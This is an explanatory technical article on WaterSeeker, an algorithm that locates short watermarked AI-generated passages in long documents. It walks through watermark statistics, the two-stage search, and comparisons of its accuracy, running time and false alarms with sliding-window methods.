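# WaterSeeker: finding short watermarked passages in long documents

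## Why a test on the whole document misses a short watermarked passage

WaterSeeker is an algorithm that looks for short passages of watermarked AI text in long, mostly unwatermarked documents. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. The model's operator creates it with a secret key, and anyone who has the key can detect it later. Detectors usually run a single test on all of a document's tokens (the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes). Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this full-text detection and point out that it fails when a model wrote only a few paragraphs of a long report. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University, posted the algorithm in September 2024 and published the final version in April 2025 in the Findings of NAACL, a companion volume to a computational-linguistics conference.

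A passage can carry a perfectly strong watermark and still vanish in such a test. The reason lies in what the detector adds up.

### Token scores

Most text watermarks are detected by scoring each token. As *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes, a keyed function computes the score from the token itself and a few tokens before it. The detector sums the scores and compares the total with what would be expected from unwatermarked text.

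The simplest case is the KGW watermark, introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023). Before the model picks a token, the system hashes the preceding token or tokens with the key. The hash seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list. The system then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, which is the raw number that the model converts into a probability. A δ of 2 multiplies the probability of each green token relative to any red token by about 7.4. Where green and red continuations were equally likely, the model now picks a green one 88% of the time. Where one red token had a probability of 99%, the model still picks it at least 93% of the time, so predictable text carries very little of the watermark.

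The detector needs neither the model nor the prompt. It rebuilds the green list at each position, scores a green token 1 and a red token 0, and counts. Someone who writes T tokens without the key should produce about γT green ones. For an actual count of G, the z-score gives the distance from that expectation in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this with half the vocabulary green and δ at 2. Their 200-token outputs contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with about 100 expected in unwatermarked text, which gives a z-score of 8.4. With a threshold of 4, they detected 98.4% of the outputs. The misses were mainly predictable text, often near-copies of text the model had memorized.

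The Aar watermark, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, replaces the random numbers used in sampling but leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Aaronson explained the rule on the podcast AXRP (2023) while working at OpenAI. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If the model gives each token a probability p, the system picks the token with the largest u^(1/p). An unlikely token has a large exponent, so it is picked only if its u is very close to 1. To anyone without the key, each token still appears with exactly probability p, so the text loses no quality.

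The detector recomputes u for each token in the text and scores it log(1/(1 − u)), which is 0.7 for a u of 0.5 and 4.6 for a u of 0.99. In unwatermarked text these scores average 1, and the sum over N tokens follows a Gamma distribution with mean N and standard deviation √N. The detector uses this distribution to calculate the p-value, the probability that unwatermarked text of that length would reach so high a sum. Watermarked text scores higher on average when the model had more choice of next token. If two continuations are equally likely at every step, the average rises to 1.5 because the watermark picks the one with the larger u, but if only one continuation is possible, the average stays at 1. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed for a given confidence grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, where entropy measures how unpredictable the model's next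 token is.

A token's score depends only on the token itself and the few before it, so when someone pastes a watermarked passage into another document, only the first few tokens of the passage lose their signal. A detector can therefore test any slice of the document, but whether it finds the watermark depends on which slice it tests.

### Dilution

Suppose a passage of L watermarked tokens sits somewhere in a document, and its tokens are green with frequency γ₁, higher than γ. The detector tests a window of W consecutive tokens. Pan and colleagues derive the z-score to expect. For a window that lies inside the passage it is

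E[z] = √W · (γ₁ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ))

and for a window that contains the whole passage plus some surrounding text it is

E[z] = L(γ₁ − γ) / √(γ(1 − γ)W)

The numerator of a z-score is the surplus of green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance fluctuations, which grows with the square root of the window length W. As long as a growing window takes in only watermarked tokens, the surplus grows in proportion to W, faster than the fluctuations. Once the window extends past the passage, the surplus stops growing but the fluctuations keep increasing. The expected score therefore rises in proportion to √W until W equals the passage length L, then falls in proportion to 1/√W. The threshold for a given false-alarm rate is practically the same at every window length, so a window that exactly matches the passage also gives the best chance of detection.

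In this example, half the vocabulary is green, and 75% of the tokens in a 200-token passage are green. This watermark is slightly weaker than the one in the experiment above.

| Window tested | Green tokens expected | Expected without watermark | Standard deviation | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens inside the passage | 75 | 50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| The exact 200 tokens | 150 | 100 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
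| 400 tokens around the passage | 250 | 200 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| The whole document, 10,000 tokens | 5,050 | 5,000 | 50.0 | 1.0 |

For windows of 200 tokens or more, Pan and colleagues use a threshold of 4.75, which an unwatermarked window exceeds about once in a million. The threshold has to be that strict because a search tests thousands of overlapping windows, each of which could raise a false alarm. For shorter windows, where the normal approximation is less reliable, they compute thresholds from the exact binomial distribution.

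The two windows with a z-score of 5.0 in the table exceed the threshold only on average. If each token turns green independently, they pass about 60% of the time, while the exact window passes more than 99% of the time. The whole document has almost no chance of passing, because its average z-score is only 1.0, which roughly one in six unwatermarked documents reaches by chance. Full-text detection runs a single test, so it could use a looser threshold. But even at 2.33, which would flag 1% of unwatermarked documents, it would catch this passage only about one time in eleven.

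By these formulas, the expected score on the whole document is the score on the exact passage times the square root of the watermarked share. The test keeps about a seventh of the score here, where the share is 2%, and would keep about a third at 10% and half at 25%. This fits the results in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), which tested watermarked fragments pasted into human-written text. Its windowed search did about as well as the ordinary z-test until only a tenth of the tokens carried the watermark, when it did much better. A windowed search needs a higher threshold, so it helps only when the watermark is heavily diluted.

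A window of the right length also loses signal if it is in the wrong place. If a 200-token window starts 100 tokens late, it covers only half the passage and the expected score drops to 3.5. A shift of about 66 tokens is enough to bring the expected score under 4.75.

Dilution affects the Aar watermark in much the same way. For Aar, the surplus is the amount by which the scores exceed an average of 1 per token, and the noise is √W. If the passage averages 1.5 per token, the expected surplus in standard deviations equals the z-scores in the table. The Gamma distribution has a heavier upper tail than the normal distribution, so Pan and colleagues set the threshold on the p-value, again at one in a million. In their simulation with a 200-token passage, the detection rate is again highest when the test covers exactly that passage.

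None of this helps if the passage itself contains too little evidence. When only 60% of its tokens are green, the expected score on the exact passage is 0.2 × √L, which reaches the threshold of 4.75 at about 565 tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' general formula for the number of tokens needed at a given green surplus gives the same figure. Even at that length, roughly half of such passages would fall short. At 200 tokens, the expected score is 2.8 and about one passage in forty would pass. Even a search that located the passage exactly would miss the rest. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more unwatermarked documents.

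### What counts as finding a passage

Pan and colleagues define the task for a long text with one watermarked segment inserted at a random position. The algorithm has to return yes or no and, if yes, a list of start and end positions. They measure localization, or finding where the watermarked tokens are, by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of tokens that the found and true passages share divided by the number that they cover together. If the true passage runs from token 5,001 to token 5,200 and the algorithm returns 5,051 to 5,250, the passages share 150 tokens and together cover 250, so the IoU is 0.6. A detection counts as correct only if the answer is yes and the IoU exceeds a set minimum.

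This requirement is sensible, because a reader learns very little from being told only that a 10,000-token document contains watermarked text. It also rules out full-text detection almost by definition. If a full-text test did detect the watermark in the example document, the span it reported would be the whole document, which has an IoU of 0.02. The 100-token and 400-token windows from the table each have an IoU of 0.5.

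### Searching with windows

When the best window is the exact passage but its location is unknown, the obvious remedy is to try every window. WinMax, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in their reliability paper, does this. It scores all tokens once, computes the z-score of every continuous span, and keeps the highest. Running totals make this easier because the green count of any span is the difference between two totals. The maximum over so many spans is high even in unwatermarked text, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold by comparison with such text.

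A document of 10,000 tokens has 50,005,000 spans. A user can reduce this to about 2.9 million by testing only lengths from 100 to 400 tokens. WinMax-50 reduces the number further by increasing the window length in steps of 50 tokens, while still moving the starting point one token at a time. It would test about 68,000 windows in the same range. This loses little sensitivity, because the score falls fairly slowly as the window becomes longer or shorter than the passage. A 225-token passage that is 75% green has an expected score of 7.5 on the exact window and about 7.1 on a window of 200 or 250 tokens.

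WinMax returns only its best span, so it reports just one passage when a document contains several watermarked ones. That span may also not match the passage exactly, because a chance run of green tokens just outside the passage will extend it, and a run of red tokens just inside the edge will shorten it.

Pan and colleagues built a search that takes less computation as a baseline, the fixed-length sliding window (FLSW). It moves a window of one length through the text, flags each position where the score exceeds the threshold, and joins flagged windows that are close together. FLSW-200, with a window of 200 tokens, tests 9,801 windows in a 10,000-token document. It can also report more than one passage.

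The drawback of this saving is that a window dilutes the score of any passage shorter than itself. A 100-token passage that is 75% green has an expected score of 5.0 on its own but 3.5 inside a 200-token window. Long, weakly watermarked passages have the opposite problem. An 800-token passage that is 60% green has an expected score of 5.7 as a whole, but at most 2.8 in any 200-token piece. Even when the passage and window are the same length, the detected boundaries are imprecise. In the worked example, a window can extend about 65 tokens past either end of the passage and still reach the threshold on average, so the joined span would cover about 330 tokens instead of 200, for an IoU of about 0.6.

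### Earlier searches for watermarked substrings

*Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes two searches other than WinMax, both from 2023. Pan and colleagues are therefore not quite right to call WinMax, to the best of their knowledge, "the only existing work addressing this scenario".

One is by Aaronson, who said in a November 2022 talk, published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, that one could in principle take a long text and isolate the parts that probably came from GPT. According to Zhao and colleagues, his method gives every interval of the text a "watermark plausibility score", which is the square of the summed token scores, divided by the length of the interval, minus a constant. If the detector first subtracts the unwatermarked average of 1 from each token score, the squared sum divided by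 the length equals the square of the number of standard deviations between the interval's total and its expected value, so the method favors the same kind of interval that WinMax does. It looks for the set of intervals with the highest total score. Aaronson cut the running time for a text of n tokens from the order of n² steps to n^1.5. For 10,000 tokens, that is a reduction from a hundred million steps to one million, ignoring constant factors.

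The other comes from cryptography. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) constructs a watermark for which nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish watermarked text from the model's ordinary output. Its detector works on any text that contains a consecutive substring with enough empirical entropy, which is roughly the number of random bits that went into generating it. This condition is related to the limit on weak passages but stricter. It depends on randomness rather than length, so a long quotation that the model reproduced from memory would not qualify. Zhao and colleagues put the detector's running time at n².

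The idea of searching for a watermarked passage inside a longer text was at least a year old when WaterSeeker came out, and the main improvement left for Pan and colleagues to make was speed. Their algorithm first marks regions with unusually high scores and then tests only the spans inside them, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the document.

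## How WaterSeeker narrows the search and tests what remains

Pan and colleagues call this two-stage approach "first locate, then detect". The example here is again the 10,000-token document from the table above, with its 200-token watermarked passage at positions 5,001 to 5,200. Half the vocabulary is green, and 75% of the tokens in the passage are green.

### First stage: marking regions

WaterSeeker scores every token once, slides a 50-token window along the document one token at a time, and takes the average score in each window. This average is the share of green tokens for KGW and the mean token score for Aar. WaterSeeker computes no z-scores or p-values at this point, so a running total is enough to compute the averages.

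The example document has 9,951 windows. A window in the background contains 25 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3.5, and a window inside the passage contains 37.5. The two groups overlap a little, so the algorithm needs a cut-off, which it calculates from the document itself:

cut-off = m + θ₁(t − m)

Here m is the mean of all window scores and t is the mean of the 20 highest. Pan and colleagues set θ₁ to 0.5, which puts the cut-off halfway between the two. They use the top 20 so that the cut-off rises and falls with the watermark's strength.

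In the example, m is 0.505. Suppose the 20 highest windows average 0.85, which is above the passage's 0.75 because these are the stretches that happen to have the most green tokens. The cut-off is then about 0.68, so a window needs at least 34 green tokens out of 50. About 90% of the windows that lie wholly inside the passage reach this. By the exact binomial distribution, 0.8% of background windows also reach it. This is about 75 windows, but neighboring windows share 49 of their 50 tokens, so they form only a few clusters.

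WaterSeeker next joins outlying windows separated by no more than 100 tokens. This bridges the gaps left by the one window in ten inside the passage that doesn't stand out as an outlier. WaterSeeker then drops fragments below a minimum length. The commands that Pan and colleagues publish with their code set this minimum at 100 tokens, which removes most of the clusters that arise by chance.

On average, a window that straddles the edge of the passage reaches the cut-off when it contains about 36 watermarked tokens. The first outlying window therefore starts about 14 tokens before the passage, and the last one ends about 14 tokens after it. The marked region runs from roughly token 4,987 to 5,214.

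These boundaries depend on where a region ends within its last window, which the pseudocode leaves out. The algorithm stores each window under its starting position, so a region that ended at the last stored position would stop about 35 tokens before the end of the passage. But Pan and colleagues state that a region normally begins less than 50 tokens before the passage and ends less than 50 tokens after it. This is possible only if the region extends to the last token of the last window.

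### Second stage: testing spans

For each region, WaterSeeker tries every span that starts in the first 50 positions and ends in the last 50, which makes 2,500 spans whatever the region's length. It runs the full watermark test on each span and keeps the most significant result (the highest z-score for KGW or the lowest p-value for Aar). If that result passes the threshold, WaterSeeker reports a watermark and returns the span's start and end. It can report several passages because it tests each region separately.

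In the example, the candidate starts run from 4,987 to 5,036 and the ends from 5,165 to 5,214. The exact passage is among the candidates. Its expected z-score is 7.1, compared with 6.6 for the untrimmed region of 228 tokens. Both are far above the threshold of 4.75, so trimming hardly changes the detection result, but it improves the reported boundaries.

The gain is larger for weaker passages. Suppose only 70% of the 200 tokens are green and the region is 25 tokens too long at each end. A test on the whole region would succeed about 63% of the time, and a test on the exact passage about 84%. Since WaterSeeker takes the best of 2,500 spans, it does at least as well as a test on the exact passage whenever that passage is among them.

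Each of these tests uses the one-in-a-million threshold described earlier. For KGW spans of fewer than 200 tokens, Pan and colleagues compute an exact binomial threshold for every length in advance, raising the minimum z-score in steps of 0.01 until the probability of reaching it by chance is low enough. When half the vocabulary is green, the exact thresholds make little practical difference. A 200-token span needs 134 green tokens, a 100-token span needs 74 and a 50-token span needs 42, and the normal approximation gives the same counts. The approximation fails only for very short spans. The shortest span that can pass is 20 tokens long, and all 20 must be green.

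Aar doesn't need such a list because its p-value already accounts for length. A 200-token span must average a score of about 1.37 per token to pass, and a 100-token span about 1.55.

The one-in-a-million rate applies to a single span, and the false positive rate for whole documents is much higher.

### Consequences of the design

Pan and colleagues do not discuss the following points, but they can be worked out from the algorithm.

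The cut-off is relative, so the first stage finds candidates even in a document without any watermark. In 10,000 tokens of clean text, the 20 highest windows would average roughly 0.72, which puts the cut-off at about 0.61. A window then needs only 31 green tokens to pass, and about 6% of all windows have that many. Several regions will probably survive the length filter, and only the threshold in the second stage can reject them. The published formula has a floor that keeps the cut-off at least 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, but here the floor would also be about 0.61 and would change nothing. The commands published with the code set the floor to zero.

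A strong passage can also make a weak one harder for the first stage to find. For example, a 400-token passage that is 65% green has an expected z-score of 6.0, so a test on the exact passage would usually catch it. If it is the only watermarked passage in the document and the top 20 windows average 0.78, about half of its windows reach the cut-off. If the document also contains a very strong passage that raises the top-20 average to 0.96, the cut-off rises to about 0.74 and only 12% of the weak passage's windows reach it. The first stage may then mark only part of the weak passage or miss it. The main experiments could not reveal this problem because each watermarked test document contained only one watermarked passage.

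Something similar happens when most of a document is watermarked, because the first stage relies on a large amount of unwatermarked text to keep the mean m low. Without it, m rises toward the level of the watermarked text, and the cut-off ends up above that level. In a document that is 75% green throughout, fewer than one window in ten would exceed the cut-off. WaterSeeker might still report a watermark, but it would mark scattered pieces instead of the whole text.

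The second stage can only trim a region, so it cannot recover tokens that the first stage leaves out. If no window in the first 150 tokens of that 65% green passage reaches the cut-off, the remaining 250 tokens have an expected z-score of 4.7. The test then detects the passage about half the time, compared with nine times in ten for the whole passage. A gap of more than 100 tokens in the middle is worse, because it splits the passage into two regions that WaterSeeker tests separately, and each 200-token half has an expected z-score of only 4.2.

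Trimming is also limited, because the second stage can remove at most 49 tokens from each end, while the 100-token tolerance allows a chance cluster in the background to be joined to the passage from farther away. By a rough estimate, this makes the region too long to trim properly in about one document in ten under the example's assumptions. The damage is usually modest. With 55 surplus tokens, the expected z-score of the 200-token passage is still 6.3, and the IoU is about 0.78.

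Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar object in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) that a single high token score raises the average of every window that contains it, which can create a false candidate. This matters more for Aar than for KGW. One green token adds at most 0.02 to a KGW window's average, but an Aar token with a u of 0.999 contributes 0.14 to 50 windows in a row, about as much as a typical chance fluctuation. Their algorithm, WISER, bases its cut-off on what unwatermarked text would produce, so a strong passage cannot raise the cut-off. WISER also widens each region before refining the ends, which may recover tokens that the first stage missed.

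### The cost of the search

Pan and colleagues give the running time as O(N + W²) for a document of N tokens and a window of W. The first term covers scoring the tokens, averaging the windows and joining the outliers, which all take time proportional to the document's length. The second covers the 2,500 spans in a region. Since W² is smaller than N in a 10,000-token document, they treat the total as linear in N.

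The formula counts only one region. With R regions the running time is O(N + RW²), and four regions require as many span tests as the example document has tokens. Candidate regions that arise by chance also appear at a fairly constant rate per token, so a document twice as long should have about twice as many of them. The running time still grows in proportion to N, but each additional token adds more work than the formula implies. A 10,000-token document has room for fewer than a hundred separate regions, so the second stage tests fewer than 250,000 spans. A WinMax search over lengths from 100 to 400 tests about 2.9 million, which is nearly 1,200 times as many as WaterSeeker tests when there is only one region.

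This estimate counts each span test as one step, which is reasonable for KGW if the program keeps running totals. If it instead adds up the tokens of every span afresh, it takes longer on long regions. For Aar, running totals supply the sum, but the program must still evaluate the Gamma distribution for each span, so Aar benefits most from a small number of spans.

Pan and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can do better than linear time, because it has to examine every token at least once. A detector could skip some tokens and still notice a long passage. But if passages can be as short as a few hundred tokens, it must sample every part of the document, so the work still grows in proportion to N. WaterSeeker therefore matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, as does WinMax once the user fixes the range of window lengths. WaterSeeker's practical advantage is its smaller constant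 factor.

### Tests of each stage

To check the first stage, Pan and colleagues compared the regions it marked with the actual watermarked passages. In the final version of their paper, the regions covered between 92% and 99% of the passage on average, depending on the type and strength of the watermark. The average offsets at both ends were smaller than one window.

In the preprint, which used a somewhat different test set, coverage fell as the watermark weakened. For KGW it was 99.2% at a δ of 2, 98.4% at 1.5 and 95.3% at 1. On average, regions began 14 to 31 tokens away from the true start and ended 25 to 33 tokens away from the true end. The 14 tokens calculated for the example are at the low end, as expected, because a region begins at the first window that reaches the cut-off, and by chance a window can do so before it contains 36 watermarked tokens.

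These averages support the claim that the second stage can usually reach the exact passage, but they do not show how often it can. An average offset of 25 tokens could include a minority of regions that are off by 100, and an average coverage of 95% could mean that most passages lose a few tokens or that a few lose nearly everything.

For the second stage, Pan and colleagues compared the full algorithm with a version that runs one test on each region as the first stage marked it. The full algorithm had the higher F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

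| Watermark | One test per region | With the second-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.817 | 0.872 |
| Aar | 0.765 | 0.819 |

Most of what WaterSeeker achieves is thus already present after the first stage and a single test. The search over spans adds about 0.05.

The preprint reports results separately for text from Llama 2 and Mistral, two open language models with about 7 billion parameters each. On KGW text, the second stage reduced the share of missed passages from 33% to 27% for Llama 2 and from 27% to 17% for Mistral. On Aar text, the share fell from 40% to 33% for Llama 2 and from 51% to 48% for Mistral. Average IoU rose by 0.06 to 0.09 across the four test sets.

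Some of this improvement came from allowing more false alarms. On the KGW test set with Llama 2, the algorithm flagged 9 of 300 unwatermarked documents, up from 3. This is a predictable effect of keeping the best of 2,500 results without changing the threshold. The F1 scores account for these errors, but a comparison at equal false positive rates would probably show a smaller gain.

### Why the window has 50 tokens

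Pan and colleagues chose the window length based on a case study of one KGW passage and one Aar passage, each with 500 tokens of text on either side. They plotted the average scores for windows of 1, 10, 30 and 50 tokens. At 10 tokens or fewer, the curves fluctuated so much that the passage was hard to make out. At 30 tokens, the Aar curve was still unstable inside the passage. Both curves were smoothest at 50 tokens.

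The arithmetic for KGW leads to the same conclusion. Longer windows average out more noise, but the number of spans in the second stage grows with the square of the window length.

| Window length | Standard deviation of the green share in clean text | Spans tested per region |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 100 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 900 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 2,500 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

The cut-off would fail with 10-token windows. A clean document of 10,000 tokens contains, by chance, about ten such windows that are entirely green, so the 20 highest scores would average close to 1 with or without a watermark. The cut-off would then be near 0.75, which is also the average of the example passage.

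The case study did not include windows longer than 50 tokens. A 100-token window would reduce the noise by a further 30% but require four times as much computation in the second stage. The shortest passages in the experiments were 100 tokens long, so a window of that length would also dilute their signal with unwatermarked text in every position but one.

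## Accuracy and running time against sliding-window searches

Pan and colleagues compared the search methods on four sets of documents, one for each combination of watermark (KGW or Aar) and model (Llama 2 or Mistral). Each set has 300 documents with a watermarked passage and 300 without. They generated passages of 100 to 400 tokens by prompting the models with web text from the C4 corpus, then inserted each passage at a random position in about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The watermark strength varies between passages, with δ set to 2, 1.5 or 1 for KGW and the sampling temperature set to 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3 for Aar. A higher temperature makes the model's choices more random and the Aar watermark stronger.

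These results date from 2024, and both models are now old. A model with more predictable output would leave a weaker watermark at the same settings, so the detection rates may not hold for current models. The ranking of the methods will probably hold up better, because they all use the same token scores.

### What the speed costs in accuracy

On Llama 2 text watermarked with KGW, WaterSeeker had an F1 score of 0.872, while WinMax-1, which tests every window length, scored 0.885. With equal numbers of false positives, WinMax-1 would find about six more passages out of 300. WinMax-1 took 1,632 seconds (27 minutes) per document, about 930 times as long as WaterSeeker's 1.75 seconds. WaterSeeker was also about 20 times faster than WinMax-50, with similar accuracy.

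WaterSeeker spends almost all of its 1.75 seconds scoring the tokens, which every method has to do. A single full-text test took 1.70 seconds, so the search added only about 0.05 seconds.

The factor of 930 depends heavily on how WinMax is set up. When Pan and colleagues limited it to window lengths from 100 to 400, it took 14.2 seconds on a KGW document, only eight times as long as WaterSeeker. For Aar, the same limited search took 2,734 seconds, compared with 1.68 for WaterSeeker, because the program evaluates the Gamma distribution for every window. Someone with a few KGW documents and a rough idea of the passage length could therefore use WinMax, but it would be impractical for Aar or for large collections.

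Running time also depends on the implementation. WinMax-1 tests about 50 million spans in 1,632 seconds, or about 33 microseconds per span. With running totals, scoring a KGW span takes little more than a subtraction and a division, which a current processor can do far faster than that. A better implementation of WinMax-1 would probably remove much of WaterSeeker's speed advantage for KGW, though it would help less with Aar.

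Further tests used shorter documents and a stricter rule that counted a detection only if its IoU exceeded 0.5. The table gives the results for KGW-watermarked passages generated by Llama 2 and placed within 5,000 tokens of other text. The times are for 10,000-token documents. The full-text row ignores the IoU requirement, which full-text detection could never meet.

| Method | False positives | Passages missed | F1 | Average IoU | Seconds |
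|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text detection | 0% | 99.0% | 0.020 | 0.001 | 1.70 |
| WinMax, lengths 100 to 400 | 0.3% | 31.7% | 0.810 | 0.621 | 14.16 |
| WaterSeeker | 0.3% | 35.7% | 0.781 | 0.570 | 1.75 |
| FLSW-100 | 0% | 52.0% | 0.649 | 0.413 | 1.76 |
| FLSW-200 | 0% | 45.7% | 0.704 | 0.404 | 1.76 |
| FLSW-300 | 0.3% | 66.3% | 0.502 | 0.297 | 1.79 |
| FLSW-400 | 0.3% | 86.7% | 0.235 | 0.230 | 1.80 |

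With Mistral, WinMax again missed the fewest KGW passages (22.7%), followed by WaterSeeker (24.3%) and FLSW-200 (35.0%). All the window searches missed more Aar passages than KGW passages, but the order of these three stayed the same for both models.

### Why a fixed window falls behind

FLSW costs as much as WaterSeeker and finds less, because no single window length suits both short, strong passages and long, weak ones. Take a 120-token passage that is 80% green and a 400-token passage that is 65% green. Tested exactly, both are easy to detect, with expected z-scores of 6.6 and 6.0. These are the expected scores in fixed windows:

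| Window | Short, strong passage | Long, weak passage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 200 tokens | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| 400 tokens | 3.6 | 6.0 |

With a threshold of about 4.75, the 100-token window usually catches the first passage and the 400-token window usually catches the second. The 200-token window is a compromise, which may be why it did best among the fixed lengths on KGW text. When Pan and colleagues sorted passages by length and strength, they likewise found that each fixed window did well on passages close to its own length and poorly on others, while WaterSeeker handled the whole range.

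The stricter rule makes the longest windows look worse at detection than they are. FLSW-400 always reports at least 400 tokens, so its IoU with a passage of fewer than 200 tokens is below 0.5 even if it detects the watermark. If passage lengths were spread evenly between 100 and 400 tokens, FLSW-400 would fail on a third of the passages for this reason alone. But FLSW also does worse than WaterSeeker in the main experiment, where the location hardly matters.

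### Shorter documents, several passages and edited text

Pan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,000 and 500 tokens of surrounding text. The figures below are the shares of KGW passages from Llama 2 that each method missed. As before, the location requirement applied to every method except full-text detection.

| Surrounding text | Watermarked share | Full-text | WinMax | WaterSeeker | FLSW-200 |
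|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | 2–7% | 99.0% | 31.7% | 35.7% | 45.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 5–17% | 96.7% | 25.7% | 28.7% | 42.0% |
| 500 tokens | 17–44% | 78.7% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 38.3% |

WaterSeeker came close to WinMax but missed more passages, by 0.7 to 5.7 percentage points, with both watermarks, both models and all three document lengths. In three of the four combinations of watermark and model, the gap was widest in the shortest documents. This is to be expected, because WaterSeeker's relative cut-off rises when watermarked text makes up a large part of the document. But the effect is small, and 300 passages per test are too few to be sure of it.

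Full-text detection did poorly in the shortest documents partly because its threshold was strict, not just because the surrounding text diluted the watermark. A 250-token passage that is 75% green, with 500 other tokens around it, gives the whole document an expected z-score of 4.6. That is just below the one-in-a-million threshold, but a single test on the whole document doesn't need such a strict one. With a threshold that flags 1% of unwatermarked documents, the test would catch this passage about 99% of the time. Full-text detection produced no false positives in these experiments, so its threshold could have been looser. It may be good enough for a user who only wants to know whether a two-page text contains watermarked material.

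WaterSeeker has an advantage over WinMax on documents with several watermarked passages, because WinMax returns only its best span. Pan and colleagues therefore used one passage per document when they varied the document length. Bonnerjee and colleagues later tested documents with five passages, and WaterSeeker did much worse than their own algorithm.

Edits inside a passage weaken the evidence for every search method. If KGW hashes only the preceding token, substituting a token disrupts its own score and the next token's. Random substitutions in 10% of the tokens would therefore leave about 81% of the scores intact. In a 200-token passage that was 75% green, the green share would fall to about 70% and the expected z-score from 7.1 to 5.7. Deletions do slightly less damage because each one disrupts only the next token's score. With 10% of the tokens deleted, the expected z-score is about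 6.0. A passage this strong usually remains detectable after light editing, but one that only just reached the threshold would not.

### What counts as a hit

In the main experiment, any overlap between the reported span and the true passage counts as a detection. The evaluation command that Pan and colleagues published sets the minimum IoU to zero. An F1 score of 0.872 is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the reported boundaries are.

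In another version of the paper, Pan and colleagues applied the stricter rule to 10,000-token documents. They reported that WaterSeeker missed 31% of the KGW passages from Llama 2, compared with about 21% under the lenient rule at the same false positive rate. If the documents were the same, WaterSeeker detected but poorly located about one passage in ten. The average IoU was 0.62, which appears to count missed passages as zero. If so, the passages it found had an average IoU of nearly 0.8. That is accurate enough to direct a reader to the right paragraph, but not to determine who wrote a particular sentence.

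### False alarms

Because the span tests overlap, Pan and colleagues could not calculate the false positive rate for whole documents and estimated it by simulation. They generated 10,000 sequences of 10,000 random token scores for each watermark. WaterSeeker flagged 0.54% of the KGW sequences and 0.42% of the Aar sequences.

False-alarm rates were higher on real Wikipedia text than in simulation. In the Llama 2 sets, WaterSeeker flagged five of 300 unwatermarked documents (1.7%) for KGW and three of 300 (1.0%) for Aar. The 95% confidence interval for the KGW rate runs from about 0.5% to 3.9%. If the true rate were the simulated 0.54%, five or more false alarms would occur about one time in forty, so chance is a possible but weak explanation.

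Repetition is a more likely cause. The simulation drew every score independently, but real text repeats phrases, and a repeated phrase gets the same scores each time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had warned that a frequently repeated pair of tokens can inflate the green count. If one pair occurs 30 times in a 200-token span and its second token is green, the span reaches the threshold of 134 when at least 104 of the other 170 tokens are green. The probability of that is about 0.2% instead of one in a million.

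*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of watermark detection, gives an extreme example of a false alarm caused by repeated tokens. An unwatermarked text of 256 tokens about a genus of insects gets a p-value of 10⁻²¹, which no reasonable threshold would reject as a detection. The remedy is to count each combination of context and token only once, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues had also recommended. Pan and colleagues' formulas add up all tokens, including repeats.

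Even a false positive rate of 1.7% can make many of the flags wrong when few documents contain watermarked text. Suppose someone checks 10,000 documents and 5% of them contain a passage like those in the experiment. WaterSeeker would find about 393 of the 500 passages and wrongly flag about 158 of the 9,500 clean documents, so about 71% of its flags would be right. That share would be 88% at the simulated false positive rate. If only 1% of the documents contained a passage, it would drop to about 32% at the measured rate.

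The published F1 scores don't reflect this problem because half of the test documents contain a watermark, so about 98% of the flags are right. If only 5% of the documents contained one, the same detector's F1 score would be about 0.75 instead of 0.87.

Lowering the threshold probability reduces false alarms but also detects fewer passages, as Pan and colleagues acknowledge. A safer approach is to run the complete search on unwatermarked text and set the threshold from the results, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues did for WinMax. This accounts for both the many overlapping tests and ordinary repetition, as long as the sample resembles the documents to be checked. Estimating a false-alarm rate near 0.1% would take thousands of unwatermarked documents.

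### Whether WinMax is an upper bound

Pan and colleagues call WinMax the upper bound of detection performance because it tries every window and so always includes the exact passage. This is correct in the sense that, if both methods use the same threshold for each span and WinMax covers all lengths, WinMax tests every span that WaterSeeker tests and so flags every document that WaterSeeker flags. But that includes WaterSeeker's false alarms, so WinMax doesn't necessarily find the most passages at a given false positive rate.

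Statisticians studied this question long before text watermarks. In *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, Chan and Walther (2011) analyzed the search for a signal of unknown length in random noise. They proved that taking the maximum over all windows is optimal only for the shortest signals, and that the loss for longer ones "can be considerable".

A document has room for many more short windows than long ones. Ten thousand tokens hold 500 non-overlapping windows of 20 tokens but only 25 of 400, so the short windows produce higher scores by chance. If only these windows counted, a false alarm rate of 1% per document would require a z-score of about 4.1 for the short windows and 3.4 for the long ones. A search with one threshold for all lengths has to use the higher value. A 400-token passage that is 60% green would then pass slightly less than half the time, compared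 with about three-quarters of the time if long windows had their own threshold. Overlapping windows raise all these thresholds, but the difference between short and long remains.

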